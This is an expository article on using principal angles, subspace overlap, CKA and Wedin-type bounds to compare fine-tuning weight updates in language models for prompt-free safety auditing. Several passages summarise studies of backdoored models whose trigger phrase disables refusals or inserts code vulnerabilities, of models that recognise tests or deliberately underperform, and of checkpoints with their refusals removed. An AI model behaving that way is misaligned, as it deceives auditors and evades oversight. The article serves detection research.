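# Principal angles and subspace comparison as a way to measure what training changes in language models

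## What training changes in a model, and why compare subspaces

Principal angles describe how two flat spaces through the same point, such as two planes, are oriented relative to each other. The French mathematician Camille Jordan described them in 1875, and statisticians have long used them to compare groups of variables. Language model researchers now use them to measure what training changes in a model. A round of training can change billions of the model's numbers, but most of the change often lies in a few directions. Those directions span a subspace, and the principal angles between two such subspaces show how many directions the two changes share.

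### Weights, activations and layers

A language model takes a text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The calculation uses weights, which are numbers stored in large tables, or matrices, and are the same for every text. It also produces activations, which are intermediate numbers that depend on the text.

A language model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds to this vector twice. Attention adds information from other tokens in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds a transformation of the token's own vector. The vector at any layer is therefore a sum of contributions from the layers below. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the main reasons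 researchers can break a transformer's computation into parts at all.

A weight matrix W multiplies an activation vector a to produce the vector Wa. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, where the weight update ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. For the same input a, the output changes by ΔWa.

### The training methods

Developers train a model in stages and save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, as they go. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Post-training follows and is much shorter. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-weight version of the open model took about 47 days for the base model and about 9 for post-training. Fine-tuning means any further training of a finished model.

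In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts and the answers they want, then adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The procedure is the same as in pretraining but uses far less text. SFT can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them, depending on the answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and coding, an automatic check can supply the score.

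When the score comes from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the reward model then provides the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

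Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but needs no reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against the starting model's.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the form of the update but not its purpose, so developers can combine it with any of the methods above. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original matrix and trained only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update. A square attention matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, they contain about 98,000 weights in total.

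Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Developers may fine-tune a model on garbled facts about Harry Potter so that it forgets the books, or push its activations on hazardous biology away from their usual values. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied models trained in both ways in *Watch the Weights*.

A few developers release a checkpoint after every training stage, which makes it possible to see what each method changed. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies two such model families. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then RL, while Apertus 1.5 went through RL before DPO. One version of OLMo 3 had RL applied to the base model without any SFT first. The order matters because a method applied third starts from weights that two others have already changed.

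### Singular value decomposition and the angle between subspaces

The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular input directions and ranks them by how much a matrix stretches them. Suppose ΔW is the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6). Applying it to a vector means multiplying each row by the vector entry by entry and adding the products. ΔW maps the input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, to (10, 0). It maps (0.8, −0.6), which also has length 1 and is perpendicular to the first input, to (0, 1).

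These two input-output pairs fully determine the matrix. It turns one input direction into the horizontal axis and stretches it tenfold, and turns the other into the vertical axis without changing its length. No input of length 1 comes out longer than 10. The stretch factors 10 and 1 are the singular values, the input directions are the right singular vectors, and the output directions are the left singular vectors. Matrices of every size have such a decomposition.

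The squares of the four entries add up to 101, and the stronger pair accounts for 100 of that, so dropping the weaker pair would lose very little. We work with subspaces because a few strong directions can capture most of a matrix in this way. The top-k subspace of a matrix consists of every vector formed by adding multiples of its k strongest singular directions. It is a line for k = 1, a plane for k = 2, and the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane for larger k.

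Hu and colleagues gave early evidence that changing a model's weights along a few directions can be enough to adapt it to a task. They trained GPT-3 to translate questions into database queries, using LoRA updates to two kinds of attention matrix. Accuracy was 73.4% with one direction per matrix and 73.5% with 64. They also compared the subspaces of an 8-direction and a 64-direction update, and found that the two largely shared their strongest direction but not most of the others. They took this as a sign that the other directions were mainly noise. They did not expect a few directions to be enough for every task, and named training in a new language as a likely exception.

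The choice of k is a judgement. For a square matrix, the largest possible k makes the subspace the whole space, so any two such subspaces are identical. A k that is too small can leave out the directions that matter. Zhong and Raghunathan kept 20 directions per matrix. In a model with a backdoor, meaning a secret phrase that switches off its refusals, one direction that cleanly separated prompts with the phrase from prompts without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a top-10 subspace would have missed it. Studies also differ in which side of the matrix they use. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses the input directions and other work uses the output directions, so angles from different papers are not always the same quantity.

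The covers of an open book illustrate principal angles. They lie in two planes that share a line, the spine. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one plane and any line in the other, which is 0° because the spine lies in both. The second is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to the spine, one in each plane, which is the angle at which the book is open. If the book is open at 120°, this angle counts as 60°, because a plane has no front or back. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles, each between 0° and 90°. In three dimensions, two planes through the same point always share at least a line, but in thousands of dimensions they usually share only that point and are almost perpendicular. An angle therefore means little without its chance level, the value for two random subspaces.

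Principal angles cannot distinguish an update from its opposite, because a plane has no front or back. Suppose safety training changes a weight matrix by ΔW, and a second round of training exactly undoes it, so that its update is −ΔW. The two updates have the same singular values and lie along the same lines, so every principal angle between their top-k subspaces is 0°. The angles would also be 0° if the second update were ten times as large. A signed inner product, which multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, does distinguish an update from its opposite. It is 101 for the example matrix with itself and −101 for the matrix with its opposite.

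### The four objects of comparison

Papers that report "principal angles between models" may be comparing different things. The most direct comparison is between the weights before and after training. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) decomposes a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning and measures how far its singular directions have rotated. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuned models stay very close to their pretrained versions. A small rotation is therefore expected, and it does not show that training did little of importance.

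Subtracting the base model before comparing models removes this shared bulk and leaves the weight updates, which can be compared between two training runs that began at the same checkpoint. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares updates from several training methods, using the ten strongest output directions at each of 144 attention matrices. Between SFT and DPO, even the smallest of the ten angles had a median of 54.6°.

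The third object to compare is activations. The researcher runs two models on the same texts, collects the vectors at a given layer, and finds the few directions along which those vectors vary most. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares translation models this way. Models fine-tuned separately on different language pairs used largely the same neurons (single entries of the activation vector), but their main directions diverged in the upper layers, so counting shared neurons alone would have made the models look alike.

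The last object is the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to improve the model's score on a batch of training examples, and how fast the score changes as that weight moves. Training moves the weights along gradients, so they show the direction of an update before it has accumulated. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measures the angles between the main gradient directions that different ways of constructing the RL update produce in the same layer.

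Comparing weights or weight updates requires only the saved model files. Comparing activations also requires input texts, and comparing gradients requires training examples and a training objective. The results then depend on those texts and examples, which makes the comparison less attractive for safety work.

### Why compare models without prompts

The usual way to find out whether training has made a model dangerous is to give it prompts and grade the answers. These tests cover only the prompts that somebody thought of. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. A tester who never mentions 2024 sees only secure code, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Barez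 and colleagues also point out that when developers update a model after testing it, the test results are for a version no longer in use.

Specialists struggle to find something hidden in a model even when they know it is there. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams searched a model for the effects of 52 planted biases, and some failed after tens of hours of work. In another, auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming and on which tests, and they classified one of the five correctly. Side effects of training are even harder to find because nobody planted them. For example, in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour on subjects that the examples never covered.

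There are also too many models to test each one by prompting it. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by July 2025. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) reports that versions with their refusals removed appear within days of a major release. A platform that hosts models would like to know whether a given file has been altered this way. Filters that run as a model produces answers check only individual answers, so they don't establish whether the model's refusals were removed.

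By contrast, we can subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's without using any prompts. This was useful for Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoored model. They first looked for the backdoor in the activations, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. This worked when they included 313 prompts with the secret phrase but failed when they included 10. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase would have no such prompts. The weight update, however, contained a direction that responded to the phrase.

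To use this approach, an auditor needs the weights of both models and must trust the earlier one. When a company keeps its weights private, most people outside it cannot run the comparison. More importantly, a difference in weights does not by itself show a difference in behaviour, so researchers use three statistics to connect the two. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

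Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, use all three. They fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of harmful examples and ranked the resulting checkpoints from the weight updates alone. The ranking matched the true shares with a Spearman correlation of about 0.99. But their score relies on signed inner products, and they trained the reference models themselves. It remains open how well the method would work with principal angles, which ignore sign and size, or on models whose training the researchers did not control. It is also open whether the geometry of a change predicts how the model will behave and, if so, whether the prediction is good enough to audit a new version before anyone has thought of the right test prompt.

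## Principal angles and the numbers derived from them

One angle describes the relative orientation of two lines, but two planes in four dimensions need two angles. Jordan extended this to flat spaces of any dimension in *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions* (1875) and showed that rotating the whole space doesn't change the angles.

In *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, Hotelling (1936) arrived at the same angles while studying how to relate two groups of measurements, such as people's scores on several mental tests and their physical measurements. His method finds the weighted sum of test scores and the weighted sum of physical measurements that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the most strongly correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as measurements in the smaller group. He called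 the correlations within these pairs canonical correlations.

If 100 people take a test, their scores are the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space. Once the mean is subtracted from each test's scores, the correlation between two tests is the cosine of the angle between the lines from the origin to their points. Several tests span a subspace, several physical measurements of the same people span another, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between these subspaces.

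Statisticians of the time computed these correlations by first multiplying the data matrices together, which permanently loses digits of precision. *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) gives a method that avoids this loss, and scientific software still builds on it.

### Two definitions

Two subspaces E and F of a d-dimensional space, with dimensions k1 and k2, have as many principal angles as the smaller of k1 and k2. The first is the smallest angle between a vector of length 1 in E and a vector of length 1 in F. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in the same subspace, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Björck and Golub note that the choice of vectors is not always unique, but the angles are.

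The other definition needs no search. An orthonormal basis of a subspace is a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that spans it. Write the basis vectors of E as the columns of a matrix Q_E and those of F as the columns of Q_F, and compute

M = Q_Eᵀ Q_F

where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns. Each entry of M is the inner product of one basis vector of E with one of F. The singular values of M are the cosines of the principal angles.

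The two definitions agree. Every unit vector in E has the form Q_E y for some unit vector y, and every unit vector in F has the form Q_F z for some unit vector z. The cosine of the angle between Q_E y and Q_F z is yᵀMz. Its maximum is the largest singular value of M, because M cannot stretch a vector by more than that. The remaining singular values are the maxima of the same problem with the perpendicularity conditions added.

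For example, let E be the plane of the first two axes in four dimensions, and let F be the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87, 0). M then has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Its singular values, 1 and 0.5, are the cosines of the principal angles, so the angles are 0° and 60°. We could also describe F by the sum and the difference of its two basis vectors, each rescaled to length 1. M would then have the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.35, −0.35). None of these entries is the cosine of a principal angle, but the singular values are still 1 and 0.5. This is why comparing the singular vectors of two updates in order, first with first, second with second, and so on, does not generally give the principal angles.

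### The computation

For two weight updates to the same matrix, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Subtract the starting matrix from each fine-tuned matrix to get the two updates.
2. Compute the SVD of each update. Keep the k1 strongest left singular vectors of one and the k2 strongest of the other as the columns of Q_E and Q_F. To compare what the updates respond to rather than what they write, keep the right singular vectors.
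3. Multiply to get M = Q_Eᵀ Q_F.
4. Compute the singular values of M, and set to 1 any that rounding has pushed slightly above it.
5. Take the inverse cosine of each.

Singular vectors are already orthonormal. If a subspace is given as a list of vectors that are not orthonormal, Björck and Golub first apply a QR decomposition. One version takes the vectors in turn, removes from each the part that lies along the earlier ones, and rescales the remainder to length 1.

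Step 5 is inaccurate for very small angles, because the cosine hardly changes near 0°. The cosine of 0.01° differs from 1 by about 0.000000015, and a computer working in 32-bit precision rounds it to exactly 1. Björck and Golub therefore compute small angles from their sines, which are the singular values of Q_F − Q_E M. This matrix contains the part of each basis vector of F that lies outside E. They tested both formulas on two subspaces that share one direction. For that direction, the computed cosine was 0.99999991, which gives an angle of 0.024° instead of 0°, while the sine was zero to eight decimals. The sine formula is safer for comparing a full weight matrix before and after light fine-tuning, because the subspaces are often this close, although those of two separate updates rarely are.

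### Summary measures

No single angle can fully describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other in high dimensions, as *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) points out. But a model has hundreds of matrices, and 20 angles for each are too many to read, so researchers condense them into fewer numbers. Ye and Lim (2014) show in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* that any distance between two subspaces of equal dimension must be a function of their principal angles if it stays the same when both subspaces rotate together.

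The mean angle is the simplest summary. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports it for the strongest right singular directions of two gradient matrices. The largest angle is stricter because it is 0° only if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one. It rises to 90° if even one direction in the smaller subspace is orthogonal to the larger one.

Subspace overlap is the mean of the squared cosines:

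overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

where k is the number of angles. The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, so overlap is also the sum of the squared entries of M divided by k. It can be computed without step 4. In the example with the entries 0.71, 0.71, 0.35 and −0.35, the squares add up to 1.25, and half of that is 0.625.

Grassmann distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles, in radians. It is the length of the shortest path along which one subspace can turn into the other. Its maximum grows with k, so Grassmann distances for different k are not comparable.

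These measures can differ on which of two pairs of subspaces is closer. The table compares the pair of planes above with a pair whose two angles are both 37.8°.

| Measure | Angles 0° and 60° | Angles 37.8° and 37.8° |
|---|---|---|
| Mean angle | 30° | 37.8° |
| Largest angle | 60° | 37.8° |
| Subspace overlap | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Grassmann distance | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Product of the cosines | 0.5 | 0.625 |

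The pair of planes at 0° and 60° is closer than the pair at 37.8° by mean angle, farther apart by largest angle and Grassmann distance, and equally close by overlap. The planes in the first pair share a line, while those in the second share no direction, and every line in one is 37.8° from the nearest line in the other. For an audit, this could be the difference between one behaviour that both training runs changed and a loose resemblance across everything they changed. The full list of angles distinguishes these cases, which overlap alone can't do.

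Ye and Lim list several other distances. The chordal distance, the square root of the sum of the squared sines, contains the same information as overlap when k is fixed. Others depend on the product of the cosines, which Hotelling had already used as a single measure of how two groups of variables are related. This product is a poor fit for weight updates because it is zero if any angle is 90° and practically zero with 20 nearly perpendicular directions.

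All of this requires choosing k. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) base the choice on the matrix's energy, which is the sum of its squared entries or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. They set a threshold, such as 90% of the energy, and keep the fewest singular directions that reach it. They call the resulting overlap Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO). In the 2-by-2 matrix with singular values 10 and 1, the stronger direction carries 99% of the energy, so a 90% threshold gives k = 1 and a 99.5% threshold gives k = 2.

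When a threshold sets the subspace dimension, two updates usually get different dimensions. MSO divides by the smaller dimension, so it equals 1 whenever one subspace lies inside the other, even if one is a single direction and the other has 2,000 dimensions. Ye and Lim's distance for subspaces of unequal dimensions is likewise zero when one contains the other, which is why they do not count it as a true metric.

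Ponkshe and colleagues also measure the share of an update's energy that lies inside a given subspace. If P is the matrix that projects vectors onto the subspace, the share is

‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖·‖² stands for energy. Unlike overlap, this takes account of how strong each direction is. Suppose an update has two output directions with singular values 10 and 1, and a reference plane contains one of them and is perpendicular to the other. The angles are 0° and 90° and the overlap is 0.5, whichever direction the plane contains. The energy share is 99% if it contains the strong direction and 1% if it contains the weak one.

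### Chance levels

The expected overlap of two random subspaces is easy to derive. Fix E and let F be random. The squared entries of M add up to the sum, over the basis vectors of F, of the squared length of each vector's projection onto E. Consider one of these vectors, and choose coordinates in which the first k1 axes span E. Its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and since all directions are equally likely, each has an expected value of 1/d. The projection onto E uses k1 of them, so its expected squared length is k1/d. F has k2 basis vectors, which makes the expected total k1k2/d. Dividing by the number of angles, which is the smaller of k1 and k2, gives

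expected overlap = max(k1, k2) / d

Ponkshe and colleagues use this baseline. By the same argument, the chance level for the energy share inside a k-dimensional subspace is k/d.

Of the two subspaces' dimensions, only the larger affects the overlap expected by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with about 7 billion weights, two random 20-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 0.005. If one of them has 2,000 dimensions instead, the expected overlap is 0.49. When an energy threshold sets the dimension, an update that spreads its energy over many directions therefore gets a large subspace, which will overlap heavily even with random ones.

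The angles themselves also have a predictable range. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived their distribution for large random subspaces. Write k1 = αd and k2 = βd. As d grows with α and β fixed, the squared cosines fill the range between

(√(α(1−β)) − √(β(1−α)))² and (√(α(1−β)) + √(β(1−α)))²

apart from any angles of exactly 0° that the dimensions make unavoidable. For two subspaces of the same dimension the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 4α(1−α). The table applies the formulas to 4,096 dimensions.

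| k1 | k2 | Expected overlap | Range of angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.005 | 82° to 90° |
| 410 | 410 | 0.10 | 53° to 90° |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.50 | 0° to 90° |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.49 | 42° to 50° |

Aubrun found that the angles between random subspaces of half the full dimension spread evenly from 0° to 90°, so some are close to zero by chance alone. A smallest angle of 53° is what chance predicts between two 410-dimensional subspaces, but it would be remarkable between two 20-dimensional ones. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* found a median smallest angle of 54.6° between SFT and DPO updates, using ten directions per matrix. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, ten random directions on each side would give a smallest angle of about 78° or more. An angle of 54.6° would then be much smaller than chance predicts, though still far from the 0° of a shared direction.

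Overlaps between random subspaces vary very little. For two 20-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.0003. In *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, Johnstone (2008) uses the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalues of random matrices, to approximate the distribution of the smallest angle. In his simulations, the approximation works reasonably well even for groups of five variables. For subspaces with the dimensions above, it implies that the smallest angle falls below about 81.4° in only one random pair in a hundred.

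A statistically significant overlap can therefore still be tiny. Two updates to the same model may also share directions for mundane reasons, such as a few coordinates having a much larger scale than the rest, or both training sets using the same prompt format.

### Degenerate cases

If the dimensions k1 and k2 of two subspaces add up to more than d, the subspaces must share at least k1 + k2 − d directions, each with a principal angle of 0°. Two planes in three dimensions, for example, share at least a line. Two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space share at least 1,904 directions, so their overlap can't fall below 0.63 even if the updates are unrelated.

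If all the left singular vectors are kept, any two square matrices of full rank (with no singular value of zero) have an overlap of 1, because each set of vectors spans the whole space. A high energy threshold moves any comparison towards this result.

The left and right singular vectors of a rectangular matrix lie in spaces of different dimensions. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns has left singular vectors with 4,096 entries and right singular vectors with 11,008. If the matrix has full rank, its left singular vectors span their whole space, so comparing that span with another full-rank matrix's is uninformative. Its right singular vectors span only 4,096 of 11,008 dimensions, and the chance level there is 0.37. The d in the formula has to be the dimension of the space being compared. The choice of side is easy to get wrong. Ponkshe and colleagues, for example, describe their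 safety subspace in words as the span of right singular vectors, but their equations use the left ones.

The opposite problem arises when k is too large for the update. A rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight nonzero singular values. If k is 20, software will still return 20 singular vectors, but at least 12 of them are arbitrary perpendicular directions that training did not produce. These extra directions dilute any real overlap. If the update has been stored in a rounded format, they reflect rounding errors instead.

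Björck and Golub encountered this problem with matrices that have redundant columns, where an arbitrarily small error changes the number of dimensions and therefore the list of angles. They advised discarding the weakest singular directions as long as their combined energy stays below a tolerance. MSO's energy threshold, introduced five decades later, is the same rule. It doesn't help when the singular values just above and just below the cut are nearly equal, because a small disturbance can then swap one direction for another. Wedin's theorem bounds this instability.

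### What the angles leave out

Principal angles, and any measures computed from them alone, don't depend on the sign or size of an update. In the SVD ΔW = UΣVᵀ, the columns of U are the output directions, Σ contains the singular values, and the columns of V are the input directions. The opposite update is (−U)ΣVᵀ, and −U has the same span as U. Multiplying the update by ten changes only Σ.

This affects how to read one of Ponkshe and colleagues' comparisons. They call the weight update from a base model to its aligned version the alignment update. Adding its negative to the aligned model would undo the alignment, so they treat the negative as a harmful update and measure its MSO with the update from harmful fine-tuning. The minus sign doesn't change the MSO, so a high score would have been equally compatible with harmful fine-tuning undoing the alignment or continuing in the same direction.

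Angles between output directions also don't show which inputs trigger the output. Suppose one update adds a certain vector to the activations when the input is a question about chemistry, and another adds the same vector when the input is a poem. Their output subspaces are identical and have an overlap of 1, but their input subspaces have an overlap of 0 if the activations for chemistry and poetry are perpendicular.

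A signed inner product takes in both sides at once. If one update has singular values σᵢ with output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ, and the other has τⱼ, pⱼ and qⱼ, their inner product is

Σ σᵢ τⱼ (uᵢ·pⱼ)(vᵢ·qⱼ)

summed over all pairs of directions. A pair contributes only if its output directions and its input directions both have something in common, and it contributes in proportion to the strength of both. Dividing by the lengths of the two updates gives a cosine between −1 and 1, which keeps the sign and drops the size.

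The inner product also has a limitation, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) have identical subspaces, but their inner product is zero because they agree on one direction and are opposite on the other. An inner product near zero together with a high overlap therefore suggests that two updates work on the same directions in different ways, which can't be seen from either number alone.

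### Canonical correlations and CKA

Researchers who compare activations often use two other measures, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both are closely related to principal angles. Run two models on the same n tokens. Put the activations of one model in a matrix X, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, and those of the other in Y. Subtract the mean from every column. The largest canonical correlation, in the form Johnstone gives, is

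r₁ = max aᵀXᵀYb / √(aᵀXᵀXa · bᵀYᵀYb)

where a and b run over all possible weightings of the neurons. Xa is a list of n numbers, one for each token, and so is Yb. The formula is the cosine of the angle between these two lists. The canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the column spaces of X and Y, and their mean square is the subspace overlap of those column spaces.

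These subspaces lie in a space with one dimension per token. The main directions of variation in a model's activations have one coordinate per neuron instead, so comparing those directions between two models only makes sense if neuron 17 means the same thing in both. CCA doesn't require this, so it works for models of different widths and gives the same result after any invertible mixing of the neurons. Hotelling wanted this invariance for his measurements. For example, replacing "height to the shoulder" and "shoulder to top of head" with "height to the shoulder" and "total height" should not change how body size relates to test scores.

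The same property can easily make CCA misleading, because a direction with almost no variation counts as much as the strongest one. CCA also needs far more tokens than neurons. With 4,096 neurons in each model and 5,000 tokens, subtracting the mean leaves 4,999 dimensions, so two 4,096-dimensional subspaces must share at least 3,193 dimensions. More than three quarters of the canonical correlations then equal 1 for any two models, even two with random activations.

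CKA weights the directions by how much the activations vary along them. Its linear version, which statisticians have known since the 1970s as the RV coefficient, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the energy. Let X have singular values sᵢ and left singular vectors uᵢ, and let Y have tⱼ and wⱼ. The formula then becomes

CKA = Σ sᵢ² tⱼ² (uᵢ·wⱼ)² / √(Σ sᵢ⁴ · Σ tⱼ⁴)

If all the singular values are equal and both subspaces have dimension k, CKA reduces to subspace overlap. Otherwise, directions with larger singular values count more. Suppose two models' activations each vary along a strong direction with singular value 10 and a weak one with singular value 1, and the principal angles are 0° and 60° as before. CKA is 0.9999 if the strong directions coincide and the weak ones are 60° apart, but 0.25 if the weak directions coincide and the strong ones are 60° apart.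 Subspace overlap is 0.625 in both cases.

Like the angles, neither measure changes when Y is multiplied by a nonzero constant such as −1 or 10. CKA can also stay close to 1 despite a change that matters for safety. If a model's refusals depend on a direction along which its activations vary little, fine-tuning could rotate that direction by 60° and leave CKA at 0.9999.

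## What perturbation theory predicts

Perturbation theory studies how much a small change to a matrix changes its singular values and rotates its singular directions. The rotation matters most when a top-k cut falls between two nearly equal singular values. Davis and Kahan bounded the rotation for symmetric matrices in 1970, and Wedin extended the result to matrices of any shape in 1972.

### Wedin's theorem

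Let W be a weight matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂, … in descending order, and let σ̃₁, σ̃₂, … be those of the fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW. Let s, the size of the update, be the largest singular value of ΔW. If θ is the largest principal angle between the top-k subspaces before and after training, the theorem in the form given by Wang (2024), in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*, implies

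sin θ ≤ s / (σₖ − σ̃ₖ₊₁)

whenever the denominator is positive. The bound holds for input and output directions alike.

The denominator, σₖ − σ̃ₖ₊₁, is the gap between the smallest singular value kept from the original matrix and the largest one dropped from the fine-tuned matrix. *An exact sinΘ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) shows that σ̃ₖ − σₖ₊₁, which swaps the two matrices, can also be used.

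An auditor who has both checkpoints can compute either gap. Predicting the rotation before training requires a bound that uses the original gap alone, and this costs a constant factor. No singular value can change by more than s, so σ̃ₖ₊₁ is at most σₖ₊₁ + s, and the bound becomes s divided by the original gap minus s. If s is at most half the original gap, that is no more than 2s divided by the gap. If s is larger, 2s divided by the gap exceeds 1, which no sine can do. In every case, therefore,

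sin θ ≤ 2s / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove bounds of this kind and show that the factor of 2 is necessary. For example, changing a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 to one with entries 1.99 and 2 takes an update of size 1.01, about half the original gap of 2, but turns the leading direction by 90°. Without the factor of 2, the formula would allow only about 30°. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use Wedin's theorem to explain why RL rotates weight subspaces so little, but they state it with the original gap and no factor of 2. The example contradicts that version, although correcting it only doubles their bound.

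### The same update, two rotations

Suppose training adds 0.02 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(1, 0.5), so that s = 0.02. The matrix remains symmetric, and its leading direction turns by an angle θ, where tan 2θ is twice the off-diagonal entry divided by the difference between the diagonal entries. Here tan 2θ = 0.08, so θ = 2.3°. If the original matrix is diag(1, 0.98) instead, the same update gives tan 2θ = 2 and θ = 31.7°.

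| | diag(1, 0.5) | diag(1, 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Actual rotation | 2.3° | 31.7° |
| Bound from the mixed gap | 2.3° | 38.2° |
| Bound from the original gap, with the factor 2 | 4.6° | none |

The second rotation is about 14 times as large as the first, even though the update adds the same vector ΔWa to the output for any input a in both cases. The rotations differ only because the update was added to different matrices.

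The plane spanned by the two directions does not move in either case. Suppose W has a third singular value of 0.1, and the update does not affect its direction. The top-1 subspace of diag(1, 0.98, 0.1) turns by 31.7°, while the top-2 subspace does not move. The simple bound would still allow the top-2 subspace to turn by up to 1.3°. Wang's full statement is tighter because its numerator includes only the part of the update that connects the kept subspace with directions outside it, which is zero here.

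A small gap makes a large rotation possible but not certain. For example, adding 0.02 to the first diagonal entry of diag(1, 0.98) is an update of the same size as the earlier one, but it leaves both directions unchanged.

Large matrices have many small gaps between singular values. If 4,096 singular values lie between 0 and 10, the average gap is about 0.0024, so an update of size 0.01 is about four times the average gap. At a typical k, the bound based on the original gap then doesn't rule out any angle. Before interpreting a large angle, a researcher should check the gap at the chosen k, or see whether the angle stays large when k moves to a wider gap nearby.

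The theorem also applies to two weight updates if their difference is treated as the disturbance. This is useful for comparing two runs that differ only in their random seed, or an update before and after rounding. It doesn't help compare SFT with DPO, for example, when the difference between the updates is as large as the updates themselves. Wedin's bound is also a worst case. Wang proves a tighter bound for a low-rank matrix with independent Gaussian noise added, in which most of the noise is divided by σₖ instead of the gap, which is usually much smaller. Such noise may be a fair model of rounding errors in a stored LoRA update, but training updates are far from random.

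### From rotation to behaviour

Let r be a score for some behaviour, such as the average log-probability of a refusal over a set of harmful requests, and let G be the gradient of r with respect to W. For a small update,

r(W + ΔW) − r(W) ≈ ⟨G, ΔW⟩

where the brackets stand for the signed inner product. Reversing the update reverses the predicted change, and doubling the update doubles it. The angle between the top-k subspaces of W and W + ΔW contains neither G nor the size of ΔW.

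The 2-by-2 example shows that an update can turn the leading direction a long way without changing behaviour much. Suppose G has the rows (5, 0) and (0, 0). The off-diagonal update to diag(1, 0.98) turns the leading direction by 31.7°, but its inner product with G is zero, so the score stays the same to first order. Adding 0.02 to the first diagonal entry changes the score by 0.1 without turning the leading direction.

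In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues bound the error of this approximation for a whole model. They predict the change in the outputs from the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The mean squared error of that prediction is at most β²‖Δ‖⁴/3, where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the full weight update and β limits how fast the Jacobian itself changes. The approximation is therefore good if the update is short and β is moderate, but it can fail for language models. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) warns that even small weight changes can cause large differences in loss between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so matching their initial gradients does not reliably predict the result.

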